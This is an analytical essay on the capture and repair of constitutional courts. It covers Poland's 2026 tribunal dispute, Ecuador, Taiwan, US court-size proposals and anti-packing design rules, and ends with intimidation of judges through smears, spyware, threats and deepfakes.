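On 30 October 2026 the new judges entered the tribunal's building, escorted by state security officers, while opposition supporters protested at the gates. The judges relied on a rule that makes the judge with the longest judicial experience acting head when the tribunal's leader cannot act (Jaraczewski 2026, *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*). Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five whom Nawrocki had refused, invoked it to suspend Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. Nawrocki turned back from a flight to Senegal and went to the building in the early hours. On 3 November the eight judges met as the tribunal's general assembly.

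The two sides disagree on almost every step:

| Question | The government and the eight judges | Nawrocki and Law and Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Are the five judges in office? | Yes. The Sejm's vote makes a judge, and the oath is ceremonial | No. They must swear in the president's presence, and their own ceremony amounted to renouncing the post |
| Could one of them suspend the tribunal's president? | Yes. He had paralysed the tribunal by keeping elected judges out | No. The suspension was part of a coup |
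| Did the assembly have its two-thirds quorum? | Yes. Eight of twelve eligible judges attended | No. Eight of fifteen attended |
| Do the tribunal's earlier rulings bind? | No. Irregular appointments tainted the whole body | Yes. A government cannot pick the rulings it likes |

The government has the better case on the oath. Marcin Wiącek, Poland's human rights commissioner, argued in an interview reported by 300Polityka (2026) that the constitution gives the choice of judges to the Sejm alone, without mentioning the president. If a president could refuse to accept the oath at will, the ordinary statute that requires it would give him a veto over the Sejm's choices. Nobody else had a claim to these seats either, unlike the three disputed seats in 2015.

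The suspension is much harder to defend. The constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski argued in Rzeczpospolita's *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (2026) that the law gives no one the power to suspend the tribunal's president, so Korwin-Piotrowska's orders had no effect. Someone can accept all five as lawful judges and still agree with him. Without the suspension, the judges were also too few for a quorum, because they reached twelve by leaving out the two suspended leaders and the last judge in a disputed seat. Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026) compares the meeting with the six-judge vote that nominated Julia Przyłębska in 2016.

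The government's strongest support comes from the EU's Court of Justice, which found in December 2025 that the tribunal was not independent or lawfully composed. That ruling gives Polish judges good reason to disregard the tribunal where EU law applies. It does not authorize ministers to withhold rulings from the official gazette, or a new judge to suspend the tribunal's leader. The defect was also becoming less serious, since the terms of most of the judges concerned had ended.

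### No court left to settle it

Poland's Supreme Court sided largely with Nawrocki on 18 November. It held that only judges who have taken their oath in the president's presence can issue valid tribunal rulings, and that rulings take effect even if the government does not publish them. By then 85 were unpublished, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government’s position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). The second holding seems to conflict with the constitution, under which rulings take effect on publication, but requiring publication lets a government block any ruling by not publishing it. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, dismissed the resolution, saying that unlawfully appointed judges had issued it. After ten years of disputed appointments, each side can find a reason to reject any Polish court that rules against it. Szczerbiak warns of a legal dualism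 in which a court's authority depends on political allegiance.

The new judges have meanwhile strengthened their control of the tribunal. In late November its disciplinary court suspended Święczkowski for twelve months, until around the parliamentary election due in autumn 2027. He called the disciplinary court's members "robed usurpers", according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). The judges also lifted his immunity from prosecution but refused to consent to his arrest. naTemat's *TK "na uchodźstwie"* reports that he considers these decisions non-existent, yet praised the judges for refusing consent. On 4 December the eight judges voted to assign pending cases to judges in alphabetical order to start on the backlog (Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach*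 (2026)).

### Ecuador dismisses a whole court

Ecuador went further in 2018, when a transitional body dismissed all nine judges of the Constitutional Court. The court had let President Rafael Correa's allies lift term limits. Correa's successor and former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, broke with him and called a referendum for February 2018 without waiting for the court's opinion on the questions.

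About 63 per cent of voters approved replacing the council responsible for many senior appointments with a transitional council, which would evaluate the officials its predecessor had appointed and could end their terms. Parliament chose the transitional council's seven members from lists that Moreno drew up. In August the council dismissed the constitutional judges, although the constitution said that those who appoint the judges may not remove them. A separate commission, not the previous council, had selected these judges. It was doubtful whether the voters had authorised the dismissals, which left no constitutional court to rule on the question.

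Ecuador had no constitutional judges for more than five months. A commission then selected nine new ones through a public competition, and they took office in February 2019. That May they ruled that the permanent council could not revisit the transitional council's decisions, a ruling that protected their own seats. But the court still acted independently of the government. It suspended parts of the security laws of a later president, Daniel Noboa, who led a march against it in August 2025.

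### Telling repair from recapture

The first test is who fills the empty seats. Ecuador's competition did fairly well on this test. Hungary has so far failed it, because Tisza kept the nomination rules that let Fidesz choose judges alone. Only four of the court's fifteen judges are new, but further vacancies could make new judges the majority. Fazekas and colleagues proposed ending the terms of every judge elected without meaningful opposition involvement and giving today's opposition a say in choosing the successors, with safeguards against obstruction. Their proposal would be safer than the 17th Amendment, though it sounds more drastic, because removing many judges is most dangerous when one party chooses the replacements. In Poland the Sejm still elects judges by simple majority, and the coalition chose all eight new judges.

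A second test is whether a new rule binds the people who wrote it. Hungary's restored fiscal review does, and so does the limit on prime ministers, though it will not affect Magyar for years. The limit on deputies is much more one-sided, because it bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from the next election, by Gizińska's count, and will barely affect a new party like Tisza. The clause that removed Sulyok binds nobody, since it applied only once. For Poland, the title of Radajewski's article raises the right question of what happens if another judge suspends Korwin-Piotrowska. Her supporters would presumably call that illegal. A fairer test will come when the reshaped tribunal rules against Tusk's government, which will then have to publish and obey the ruling.

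Due process is the third test, and all three countries did badly. Sulyok lost office without a hearing or a finding of misconduct, and no Hungarian court could examine the decision. The four judges were treated better, because they fell under a general rule that involved no accusation against them, but they had only seven weeks' notice. In Warsaw, Święczkowski was suspended by a body controlled by judges he had kept out of the building. Their refusal to let prosecutors arrest him suggests some independence from the justice minister, but does not make them impartial. Ecuador's council both investigated the judges and decided their cases.

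Ecuador's experience suggests that a court can become independent after an irregular purge if the new appointments are good. But it is a single case, and Moreno left office in 2021 without trying to stay. A weak process also does lasting damage, even when the appointments are good, because whoever wins next can use it too. If Law and Justice returns to power in 2027, its judges could cite the events of 30 October as a precedent for taking the tribunal back.

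## Appointment, tenure and size rules meant to resist packing

Making a court hard to capture is safer than repairing it afterwards. Drafters can fix the court's size, spread out vacancies or require the opposition's consent to new judges. But a rule that keeps loyalists off a court often makes it easier to leave seats empty, and it can make a court harder to repair once a party has captured it.

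### Staggered single terms

Suppose a court has n seats, judges serve one term of T years, and the terms end at even intervals. A party that chooses every new judge for y years fills n·y/T seats.

| Court | Seats filled in four years | Seats needed for a majority | Years needed to fill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seats, nine-year terms (as in Poland) | 6.7 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 16 seats, twelve-year terms (as in Germany) | 5.3 | 9 | 6.8 |
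| 9 seats, eighteen-year terms (proposed in the United States) | 2 | 5 | 10 |

In four years, a government can fill at most seven of the fifteen seats, one short of a majority, but in a second four years it can fill most of the rest. Filling a majority takes a little over half a judge's term, T, whatever the size of the court. To prevent one party from doing so, judges' terms therefore need to be about twice as long as the longest period a party is likely to govern. But voters who change the government may then wait a decade for the court's majority to change.

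Uneven vacancies weaken the protection. Five of the Polish tribunal's fifteen seats fell vacant within about a month in 2015, so both parties fought hard over them. Deaths and resignations also disturb the schedule, unless each replacement serves only the rest of the predecessor's term.

### Fixed size

Staggered terms offer little protection if the government can add seats. Suppose a party has f supporters among n judges and adds k more. It has a majority when f + k is more than half of n + k, which simplifies to k > n − 2f. The same reasoning gives the number of opponents it would have to remove:

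| Method | Condition for a majority | With 3 supporters among 9 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Add k seats | k > n − 2f | 4 new seats, for 7 of 13 |
| Remove r opponents and leave their seats empty | r > n − 2f | 4 removals, for 3 of 5 |
| Replace s opponents | s > n/2 − f | 2 replacements, for 5 of 9 |

A constitution that fixes the number of seats stops a government from packing the court by adding judges. The government could still replace judges who oppose it, which takes only half as many new judges, so a fixed size is of limited use unless the constitution also protects judges' terms and retirement ages. The constitution must also be hard to amend. Hungary's governing coalition had enough votes to amend the constitution and enlarge the court.

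### Changes of size in the United States

The US Constitution does not fix the number of Supreme Court justices, so Congress sets it by ordinary law. Congress started with six in 1789 and has changed the number seven times, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

Three of those changes came in the 1860s. Congress created a tenth seat in 1863, partly to serve the new western states, and Abraham Lincoln filled it. In 1866 a Republican Congress in conflict with President Andrew Johnson passed a law to shrink the Court to seven as justices left, and Johnson never appointed a justice. In 1869, when Ulysses Grant was president and the Court was down to eight justices, Congress set the number at nine.

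The following February, the Court held that creditors did not have to accept paper money for debts older than the law that introduced it. Grant nominated two justices the same day, one of them for the new seat, and in 1871 their votes helped reverse the ruling by five to four. Historians disagree about whether Grant chose them for that purpose.

In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt, whose economic programme the Supreme Court had repeatedly obstructed, asked Congress to add a justice for each one over 70. Six justices were past that age. Roosevelt could count on about three of the nine, so four new seats would have been enough for a majority, and six would have given him nine of fifteen. His party held 76 of the 96 seats in the Senate, but *Proposed Supreme Court changes back in the headlines* (Bomboy, 2026) recounts that the bill still failed there. Many Democrats considered it an attack on judicial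 independence. The bill also came to seem less necessary in March, when the Court upheld a state minimum wage by five to four, although the justices had voted on that case before Roosevelt announced his plan.

No legal rule defeated the plan, and none would defeat a similar one today. Because the Constitution doesn't set the Court's size, most scholars infer that Congress may choose any number of justices. A recent law review article, *Court-Stripping, Court-Packing, and Court Defying*, questions this, arguing that the Constitution's structure implies limits on changes that would prevent the Court from performing its essential functions. The argument resembles India's basic structure doctrine, but it would limit ordinary laws rather than amendments, and the justices who applied it would be protecting their own majority.

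### Proposals in Congress in 2026

Republicans tried to fix the number of US Supreme Court justices at nine by constitutional amendment. On 2 September 2026 the House of Representatives voted 212 to 206 in favour, 67 votes short of the required two thirds. One Democrat voted for it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of September 2, 2026* (2026). The amendment would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate and ratification by 38 states (de Guzman, *How Democrats Are Pushing for a Supreme Court Overhaul*, 2026).

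Its sponsor, Andy Biggs, argued that Congress should not change the Court just because it dislikes the justices. Jamie Raskin, a leading Democrat on the judiciary committee, replied that the right had already captured the Court. Fixing the Court's size preserves whatever majority exists when the rule takes effect, so both sides would have more reason to accept the rule if it took effect several elections after its adoption.

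A House bill of May 2026 would instead add four justices and raise the quorum from six to eight, according to *Legislation to Expand the Supreme Court*, a list by the campaign group Supreme 13. Democratic presidents appointed three of the current nine justices, so four more Democratic appointments would give them a majority of seven to six. A later Republican Congress could add two more seats, which would give Republican appointees eight of fifteen.

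The *Supreme Court Biennial Appointments and Term Limits Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by eleven Democrats, would change the Court gradually. Each president would appoint one justice in the first year of a term and one in the third. Only the nine most recently appointed justices would hear appeals, which make up nearly all the Court's work, so a justice would normally hear them for eighteen years. If one of the nine died, a longer-serving justice would resume hearing appeals, and the president would gain no extra appointment while at least nine justices remained.

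The bill sets a new deadline if the Senate rejects a nominee, but none if the Senate never votes, as happened to Barack Obama's nominee in 2016. Because it would be an ordinary law, a later Congress could repeal it, and most commentators think that term limits need an amendment because justices hold office "during good Behaviour". It would apply only from the first full presidential term after enactment. Donald Trump could veto it until January 2029, and if his successor signed it after taking office, the first appointments under it would come in 2033. Term limits have more support across parties than expansion does. A survey that the Brennan Center cites found that 73 per cent of Republicans and 87 per cent of Democrats favoured term limits.

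Another Democratic proposal, a constitutional amendment, would require justices with more than eighteen years' service to retire. Yemi points out in *Three Supreme Court Justices could be forced out at once under plan* that this would remove three conservatives at once. Even a neutral term limit can let one president appoint a third of the Court if its drafters do not plan the transition.

CBS News' *Democrats could dust off plans for Supreme Court reforms* reported that Democrats won both chambers in November. They are expected to have 54 senators, short of the 60 votes most bills need, but a simple majority of the Senate can change that requirement.

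### Election by supermajority

A party with 60 of a legislature's 100 seats cannot fill a court alone if electing a judge takes 67 votes, but any 34 members can then keep a seat on the court empty. Raising the threshold makes one-party control less likely but always lets a smaller minority block an election. At 75 votes, 26 members are enough.

Spain's supermajority rule has led to deadlock. Three fifths of each chamber of parliament must elect the members of the judicial council, which appoints senior judges. The council's term ended in December 2018, but the two main parties did not agree on new members until June 2024. The old members, chosen when the conservative People's Party was in government, remained in office, so the conservatives had little reason to hurry. In 2021 the left-wing majority barred the expired council from making appointments, which reduced the benefit of stalling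 but left vacancies on the Supreme Court unfilled.

A supermajority rule can also lead parties to divide the seats between them and fill their shares with loyalists. The resulting court is balanced and hard for any one party to capture, but its judges may be no more independent than they would be without the rule.

### Several appointing bodies and judicial councils

In Italy, parliament, the president and the senior courts each choose five of the fifteen constitutional judges. A party that controlled all of parliament's choices would still be three short of a majority. But the court needs eleven judges to sit, so it would stop working if parliament filled none of its five seats. From December 2024 to February 2025 it had exactly eleven, because parliament had failed to elect four. The quorum should be low enough for the court to work when one appointing body makes no appointments.

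When several bodies must agree on who fills a seat, each has a veto. South Korea's chief justice proposes Supreme Court judges, parliament consents and the president appoints. In August 2026 the chief justice proposed two candidates, and President Lee Jae-myung asked for a replacement for one of them. The chief justice refused, and a seat vacant since March was still empty in October, according to Kim Min-ji (2026) of the news site iNews24. The constitution has no rule on whether a president may ask for another name.

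Judicial councils partly reduce politicians' control over appointments, mostly to ordinary courts. In *Guarding the Guardians* (2009), Nuno Garoupa and Tom Ginsburg found little relationship between having a council and the quality of the judiciary. One reason is that a party can capture the council first. Poland's constitution requires fifteen members of its council to be judges but does not say who elects them. Other judges elected them until 2017, when Law and Justice gave that power to the Sejm. If judges control the council, senior judges may favour candidates like themselves, a common complaint about India's collegium.

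### Selection by lot

Greece's Special Highest Court settles election disputes and disagreements between the top courts over whether a law is constitutional. It draws eight of its members by lot from two of those courts for two-year terms. Daniel Epps and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed a larger lottery for the United States in *How to Save the Supreme Court* (2019). All of the roughly 180 federal appeal judges would also become justices, and randomly drawn panels of nine would sit for two weeks at a time.

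Drawing judges by lottery makes it pointless to fight over a single vacancy, but the government's share of the pool still matters. If 40 per cent of a large pool sides with the government, a random panel of nine has a pro-government majority about 27 per cent of the time, rising to 73 per cent if 60 per cent of the pool does. A patient party would therefore try to pack the pool. Different panels may also contradict each other, which encourages losing litigants to try again.

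### Taiwan's court without a quorum

Taiwan's constitution provides for fifteen constitutional justices. The president nominates them for eight-year terms and parliament approves them by simple majority. Opposition parties have controlled parliament since 2024, while the presidency belongs to Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party. That autumn the court severely restricted the death penalty, which most voters support, and annulled a law expanding parliament's investigative powers. Seven justices' terms then ended on the same day, 31 October 2024. Kuo (2026), in *Judicial Bootstrapping or Constitutional Hardball*, describes parliament's next steps as retaliation:

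1. On 20 December it passed a law under which at least ten justices had to take part in a judgment and nine had to agree to annul a law. Previously two thirds of the sitting justices could hear a case, and a majority of those in office could decide it.
2. On 24 December it rejected all seven of Lai's nominees, which left eight justices.
3. The law took effect in January 2025, and the court could no longer issue judgments.
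4. On 25 July parliament rejected seven more nominees.

Under Taiwan's new law, the remaining justices could still dismiss a petition by simple majority but could not uphold one. The president had two months to nominate replacements, according to the Constitutional Court's *History*, but parliament did not have to approve anyone.

The ruling party asked the court to annul the law. Three of the eight justices refused to take part, arguing that the quorum bound the court until somebody lawfully changed it. That left five, too few even under the old rule, since two thirds of eight is more than five. On 19 December 2025 the five annulled the law anyway. The court's opinion, as Kuo explains it, dealt with the quorum in two steps:

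1. The court could not use the disputed law to decide whether that law was valid, so the old rule applied.
2. Justices who refused to take part were like justices disqualified from a case, who do not count as sitting. Five out of five were therefore present.

The first step is the one Poland's tribunal took in 2016, and it is sound for the same reason. The second, not counting absent judges, is weak, and even one of the five justices rejected it. A quorum is supposed to stop a small group from acting for the whole court, but if absent judges do not count, two justices could have decided the case after six stayed away. Without an argument like this, though, parliament could have shut down the court permanently by ordinary law with the help of three justices.

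The three called the judgment void, and the largest opposition party vowed to file a criminal complaint against the five, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT caucus charges Constitutional Court justices with malfeasance* (2025). The Taiwan Constitutional Court has nevertheless resumed work and had announced five more judgments by mid-June 2026. It still had only eight justices in May, according to JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026), and four of their terms end in 2027.

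Taiwan's constitution already fixed the court's size and gave judges single terms, but neither rule ensured that vacancies were filled. Evenly staggered terms would have helped. About two seats would have fallen vacant each year, so a court of fifteen justices would still have had eleven after two years without appointments, enough to meet even the new quorum.

South Korea's constitutional court handled the same problem better. Three of its nine justices were due to leave on 17 October 2024 without successors, and the law required seven to hear a case. The court suspended that requirement on 14 October, while all nine were still in office.

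### Oaths, publication and deadlock

Poland's disputes over oaths and the official gazette arose because officials could block a judge or a ruling by doing nothing. A safer rule would let a newly elected judge take the oath before someone else if the president had not acted within ten days, and would make rulings effective once the court itself published them. But the president could then no longer hold up a judge's unlawful election, like Civic Platform's two premature choices in 2015, so somebody would have to challenge it quickly in court.

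Criminal law can also enforce such duties. In December 2024 South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law, and the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, became acting president. Han did not appoint the three constitutional justices parliament had chosen, although removing Yoon would take six votes and only six justices were in office. On 30 November 2026 a court sentenced Han to three years in prison. It found that he had meant to impede the impeachment, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-PM Han sentenced to 3 years in prison in dereliction of duty* (2026).

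The sentence came too late to affect Yoon's case. Parliament had impeached Han within two weeks, his replacement appointed two of the three justices, and the court removed Yoon in April 2025. The threat of prison may deter future officials, but parties can also use it against their opponents. The Korean outlet Pressian (2026) reports that the judges convicted Han while accepting that no text or precedent expressly covered acting presidents. The same day, the governing party cited the verdict when it called for the chief justice to be impeached over the empty Supreme Court seat.

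If the parties cannot agree on a judge, the fallback determines who gains by waiting:

| What happens without agreement | Who gains by waiting |
|---|---|
| The outgoing judge stays | The side that judge favours |
| The seat stays empty | Whoever wants a weaker court |
| A simple majority may choose after a delay | The majority party |
| Another body chooses | The side that controls that body |
| Each side names a candidate and a lot decides | Neither side, if both have an equal chance |

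Germany's 2024 reform combines two of these fallbacks. The outgoing judge normally stays in office until the other chamber is allowed to act. A lottery between two candidates gives neither side an advantage, but it would tempt each side to name an extreme candidate. Requiring candidates to have served a certain number of years as a judge would reduce that risk.

### Tiered amendment

All these rules can fail if a majority that dislikes them can amend them. Drafters can use tiered amendment, the approach Dixon and Landau favour, to make the rules on the court harder to change than the rest of the constitution. In Kenya, an amendment affecting judicial independence needs a referendum as well as votes in parliament. Ghana's constitution requires a referendum with at least 40 per cent turnout and 75 per cent approval to change certain articles, including those on judges' tenure and removal.

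The list of protected articles has to be complete. Ghana's list omits the article on the Supreme Court's size. That article sets a minimum of ten justices but no maximum, so a president can add judges with parliament's approval and without an amendment. The list must also include the amendment rule itself, which Hungary's four-fifths rule did not protect.

Requiring a larger majority to change the rules governing a court protects a captured court just as well as an independent one. In Hungary, a three-quarters requirement would have stopped both Fidesz in 2010 and Tisza in 2026 from changing the court without other parties' votes.

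### Whether formal rules predict independence

In *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003), Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt measured judges' formal independence under the constitution separately from their independence in practice. They found that economies grew faster where judges were independent in practice, but that formal independence alone made no difference.

James Melton and Tom Ginsburg found in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014) that, among formal protections for judges, only rules on selection and removal were associated with more independence in practice. The association was strongest under authoritarian governments. Other protections, such as guaranteed salaries, had no comparable effect. This supports concentrating on appointments and tenure, though governments that already intend to respect judges may be more willing to adopt such rules.

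Within the European Union, by contrast, Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt found in *Judicial Independence in the EU* (2020) that member states with stronger formal protection tended to have less independent judges. The rules probably did not cause this. Countries emerging from dictatorship often wrote detailed guarantees because they distrusted their politicians, while older democracies such as Denmark relied more on convention.

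These studies mostly measure whole judiciaries, often through surveys or expert ratings, and they are less informative about a constitutional court facing a government determined to control it. Poland's tribunal would have scored highly on an index of formal rules in 2015, a year before Law and Justice took over its leadership.

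## Smears, surveillance and threats against judges

A government that cannot change who sits on a court can still frighten its judges or persuade voters that the court deserves no respect. India's government frightened judges by denying promotion to those who had ruled against it. Smears, spying and threats do not require a vote in parliament, and it is often hard to prove who ordered them.

### Why governments obey courts

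Courts depend on other officials to carry out their rulings. In *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, the political scientist Georg Vanberg argues that politicians obey mainly because a government can lose votes by defying a court if the public supports the court and notices the defiance. In simplified form, a government defies a ruling when b > p × c, where b is what it gains by defiance, p is the probability that voters notice, and c is what it loses if they do.

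Suppose that a government would gain 3 percentage points of the vote by ignoring a ruling, but would lose 8 points if voters noticed, and that there is a 50% chance they would. The expected loss is 4 points, so the government obeys. If a smear campaign halves the potential loss, the expected loss falls to 2 points, and the government gains more than it expects to lose by ignoring the ruling.

Two German cases illustrate how public opinion can fail to protect a court's ruling, either because voters don't notice that it is being evaded or because they support the evasion. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled a fixed payment to political parties. Two years later parliament introduced a bonus for each party's first five million votes, which had much the same effect, and few voters follow the details of party finance. In 1995 the court annulled a Bavarian rule that required crucifixes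 in classrooms. Bavaria's response was widely noticed, but many voters supported the state, and more than 700,000 people signed a petition against the ruling. The state's new law still put a cross in every classroom and offered parents who objected only an attempt at compromise.

Judges can anticipate defiance, and Vanberg found that public opinion influences what they decide. Pressure can therefore change a ruling before anyone has to disobey it. It can also keep a candidate off the court or make it easier for officials to ignore sitting judges.

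### Whether voters punish attacks on courts

If Vanberg is right, politicians who attack a respected court should lose support. Driscoll and Nelson, in *The Costs of Court Curbing*, tested this in the United States, where public support for the Supreme Court had long been unusually high. In August 2021 they told 2,000 people about a senator who either wanted to stop the Court from deciding cases on matters such as abortion, opposed that plan, or merely praised the Court. When the description did not mention the senator's party, support for the senator, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.14 lower if the senator backed the plan than if the senator opposed it.

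Participants also divided $1,000 between the senator, the senator's challenger and a Senate race elsewhere. Without party labels, a senator who attacked the Court got $132 less, and nearly all of that money went to the challenger. When the senator belonged to the participant's own party, the senator got $104 less, of which $29 went to the challenger and most of the rest to the other race. These participants disliked the attack on the Court but were reluctant to give money to the other party.

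In an earlier experiment, 1,000 people chose between candidates who differed in party, policy and whether they supported an attack on the Court. Supporting an attack made a candidate about 4 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while sharing the participant's party added about 25 points. The penalty for supporting an attack was 15 points among the third of participants who respected the Court most, but Driscoll and Nelson could not distinguish it from zero among the other two thirds. A 4-point penalty can decide a close election, but it is unlikely to deter a government that has just won two thirds of the seats.

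Engst and Gschwend, in *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence*, asked 11,352 people in nine European countries to choose between packages of judicial reforms. On average, even government supporters preferred giving the court more staff to letting the government appoint half the court's judges. But participants objected much less to giving parliament power over the court. Requiring parliament to reconfirm every judge every three years was only 3 points less popular than hiring staff, and letting 75 per cent of parliament override rulings was 7 points less popular. This is discouraging for courts that review amendments, because the changes they most need to resist usually come from a parliamentary supermajority. Government supporters also objected less in polarised countries such as Hungary and Poland, although a comparison of nine countries cannot establish the cause.

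Public opinion may not protect a court that has lost its reputation for independence. Driscoll, Nelson and Jay Krehbiel described pandemic policies to people in four countries and varied whether a court had ruled against them. Penn State's *Professor’s new book examines public perceptions of independent courts* reports that an adverse ruling reduced support for the policy in the United States and Germany but made no difference in Poland or Hungary. A favourable ruling did not make controversial policies noticeably more popular. Governments that capture courts for their prestige may therefore gain less than they expect, though they still avoid adverse rulings.

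In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Nelson explained why the effect is limited even in the United States. A president's opponents already disapprove, so the president can lose approval only among supporters, and few of them are upset by defiance of a court. Leaders can also change their supporters' minds. *Executives Strike Back* (Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming, 2024) found more support for defying the Supreme Court among people who read that an executive from their own party was threatening to do so.

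Public opinion can shift much further outside experiments. In 2018, 83 per cent of Salvadorans said even very difficult times would not justify a president dissolving the highest court. Three years later, more than 70 per cent supported Nayib Bukele's dismissal of the constitutional judges and the attorney general. *Public Opinion Won’t Protect the Courts* (O'Donohue, 2025) attributes such reversals partly to "court-baiting", in which a leader adopts a popular but probably illegal policy and then blames the judges for blocking it. In American surveys, 82 per cent said the president should obey rulings he disagrees with, but 40 per cent said Donald Trump should continue deportations despite a court order.

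O'Donohue considers organised resistance a better safeguard than public opinion, which a government can dismiss more easily. In Israel in 2023, trade unions, law firms and military reservists joined the protests against the government's judicial plans, and the defence minister called for the plans to be suspended.

### Spying in Colombia and Poland

In the late 2000s Colombia's Supreme Court was investigating members of Congress, many of them allies of President Álvaro Uribe, for links with paramilitary groups. In February 2009 the magazine Semana revealed that the DAS, an intelligence agency that answered to the president, had been illegally spying on judges, journalists and politicians. The agency had recorded about 1,900 phone calls by Iván Velásquez, the assistant judge who coordinated the investigation. Agents also recruited people who worked close to the judges, recorded the court's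 closed sessions, and searched the judges' finances and travel for anything that might discredit them.

In 2015 the Supreme Court sentenced María del Pilar Hurtado, a former head of the DAS, to fourteen years in prison, and Uribe's former chief of staff, Bernardo Moreno, to eight years of house arrest. Uribe denied ordering the surveillance. The spying did not stop the investigation, and the court convicted dozens of politicians. But judges who suspect they are being bugged may speak less frankly to one another, and the number of convictions would not show this.

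In August 2019 the Polish news site Onet published messages between Łukasz Piebiak, a deputy justice minister, and a woman who was anonymously attacking judges critical of the government's reforms. She spread rumours about the private life of one of them, Krystian Markiewicz, the head of Poland's largest judges' association. Piebiak resigned the day after Onet's report but denied wrongdoing. Several people linked to the campaign were judges, including the woman's husband at the time, Tomasz Szmydt, who fled to Belarus in 2024. A justice ministry can do more harm than an ordinary critic because it has access to judges' personal information and influence over their careers.

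The same government used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that can copy a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. In 2024 the next government reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had already found it on the phones of Ewa Wrzosek, a prosecutor, and Krzysztof Brejza, who managed the opposition's 2019 election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of Brejza's messages. The best-documented targets were not constitutional judges, but a mix of stolen and altered material could also discredit a judge, who would have to admit that some of it was real to explain which parts were false.

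### Public campaigns in Ecuador and Germany

During President Daniel Noboa's march against Ecuador's Constitutional Court in August 2025, large posters along the route showed the judges' faces and accused them of robbing the country of peace. Noboa was entitled to criticise the court's rulings on his security laws, but blaming individual judges for insecurity put them in danger, because gangs in Ecuador have murdered judges and prosecutors.

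Noboa then asked voters to call an assembly to write a new constitution, which could have replaced the court. On 16 November more than 60 per cent voted against it. Voters also rejected foreign military bases, so the vote was about more than the court, but the campaign had not persuaded a majority to let Noboa bypass the judges.

In Germany, a campaign in July 2025 targeted Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor whom the Social Democrats had nominated to the Federal Constitutional Court. She had written that there were good reasons to think the guarantee of human dignity applies only from birth. Right-wing websites and anti-abortion groups portrayed this as support for abortion until birth. She denied supporting this, and deputies received many protest emails. Just before the vote on 11 July, an Austrian plagiarism hunter pointed to similarities between her doctoral thesis and a work by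 her husband. The Christian Democrats, who had agreed to support her, withdrew their backing, and the Bundestag postponed the election of all three candidates.

A legal opinion that Brosius-Gersdorf commissioned later rejected the plagiarism allegation. She reported threats and suspicious parcels, and gave up her candidacy on 7 August. In September the Bundestag elected a different Social Democratic nominee, along with the other two candidates.

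The two-thirds rule helped the campaign because opponents needed to win over only a few dozen Christian Democrats. Much of what they did was ordinary politics. A candidate's view of human dignity is highly relevant to a court that applies Article 79(3), and many deputies might have objected without any campaign. The distortions and threats are harder to defend. Scholars who have written on divisive questions may now hesitate to accept a nomination.

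### Threats against American judges

The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* counts threats against federal judges in fiscal years that begin on 1 October:

| Fiscal year | Threats | Judges threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 |
| 2025 | 564 | 396 |
| 2026, to 15 June | 347 | 266 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 490 threats, fewer than in 2025 and well below the peak of 2023. But Inkstick reports that incidents the Marshals classified as significant rose by 57 per cent in fiscal 2025 and were on course to rise further. Justice Elena Kagan told the Senate in July 2026 that the Supreme Court's police expected threats against the justices to increase by 38 per cent that year, after a 25 per cent rise the year before.

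Some intimidation involves no explicit threat. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Marshals Deployments Strain Court Resources as Threats Rise*, dozens of judges have received pizzas they did not order, a sign that the sender knows where they live. The deliveries are especially menacing because in 2020 a gunman posing as a delivery driver killed the son of federal judge Esther Salas at the family's home. The ABA Journal reports that after Trump complained about another judge's ruling, an activist with 1.7 million followers posted a photograph of the judge's daughter and misdescribed her work. One judge told CBS News that losing parties had always been unhappy, but that a president and an attorney general had never before called judges monsters.

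It is hard to tell whether fear has changed any rulings. NYU Law's *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* draws on interviews with 34 federal judges, but judges may not recognise their own caution, let alone admit it. Many judges have continued to rule against the administration. An Associated Press review published by Fortune (2026) found that in Trump's first fifteen months back in office, district judges ruled that the administration was violating orders in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked its actions. This suggests that disobedience is currently a bigger problem for these courts than timid judges.

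Public support for obeying court rulings may also be weakening. Polarization Research Lab's *Divergence in support for ignoring out-party court decisions* (2025) found that the gap between the parties widened from early 2025, as Republicans became more willing to disregard rulings by judges from the other party.

### Fabricated recordings and automated crowds

These campaigns required agents, informers, sympathetic media or a president with a large following, and none depended on AI. AI can replace some of that labour, but there is still little evidence that anyone has used it effectively against judges.

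Deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images) have already targeted judges. In October 2025 a lawyer tried to throw a shoe at India's chief justice, B. R. Gavai, in court. AI-generated videos insulting Gavai, some over his caste, then spread online, and police opened investigations. At a hearing the next month, Gavai said the judges had seen a manipulated video of the incident. The videos mainly humiliated Gavai, which they could do even if viewers knew they were fake.

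Someone could use an AI voice clone to fabricate a convincing recording of a judge discussing a bribe. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. No deepfake is known to have changed a constitutional ruling. Dishonest judges can also use the existence of voice clones to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

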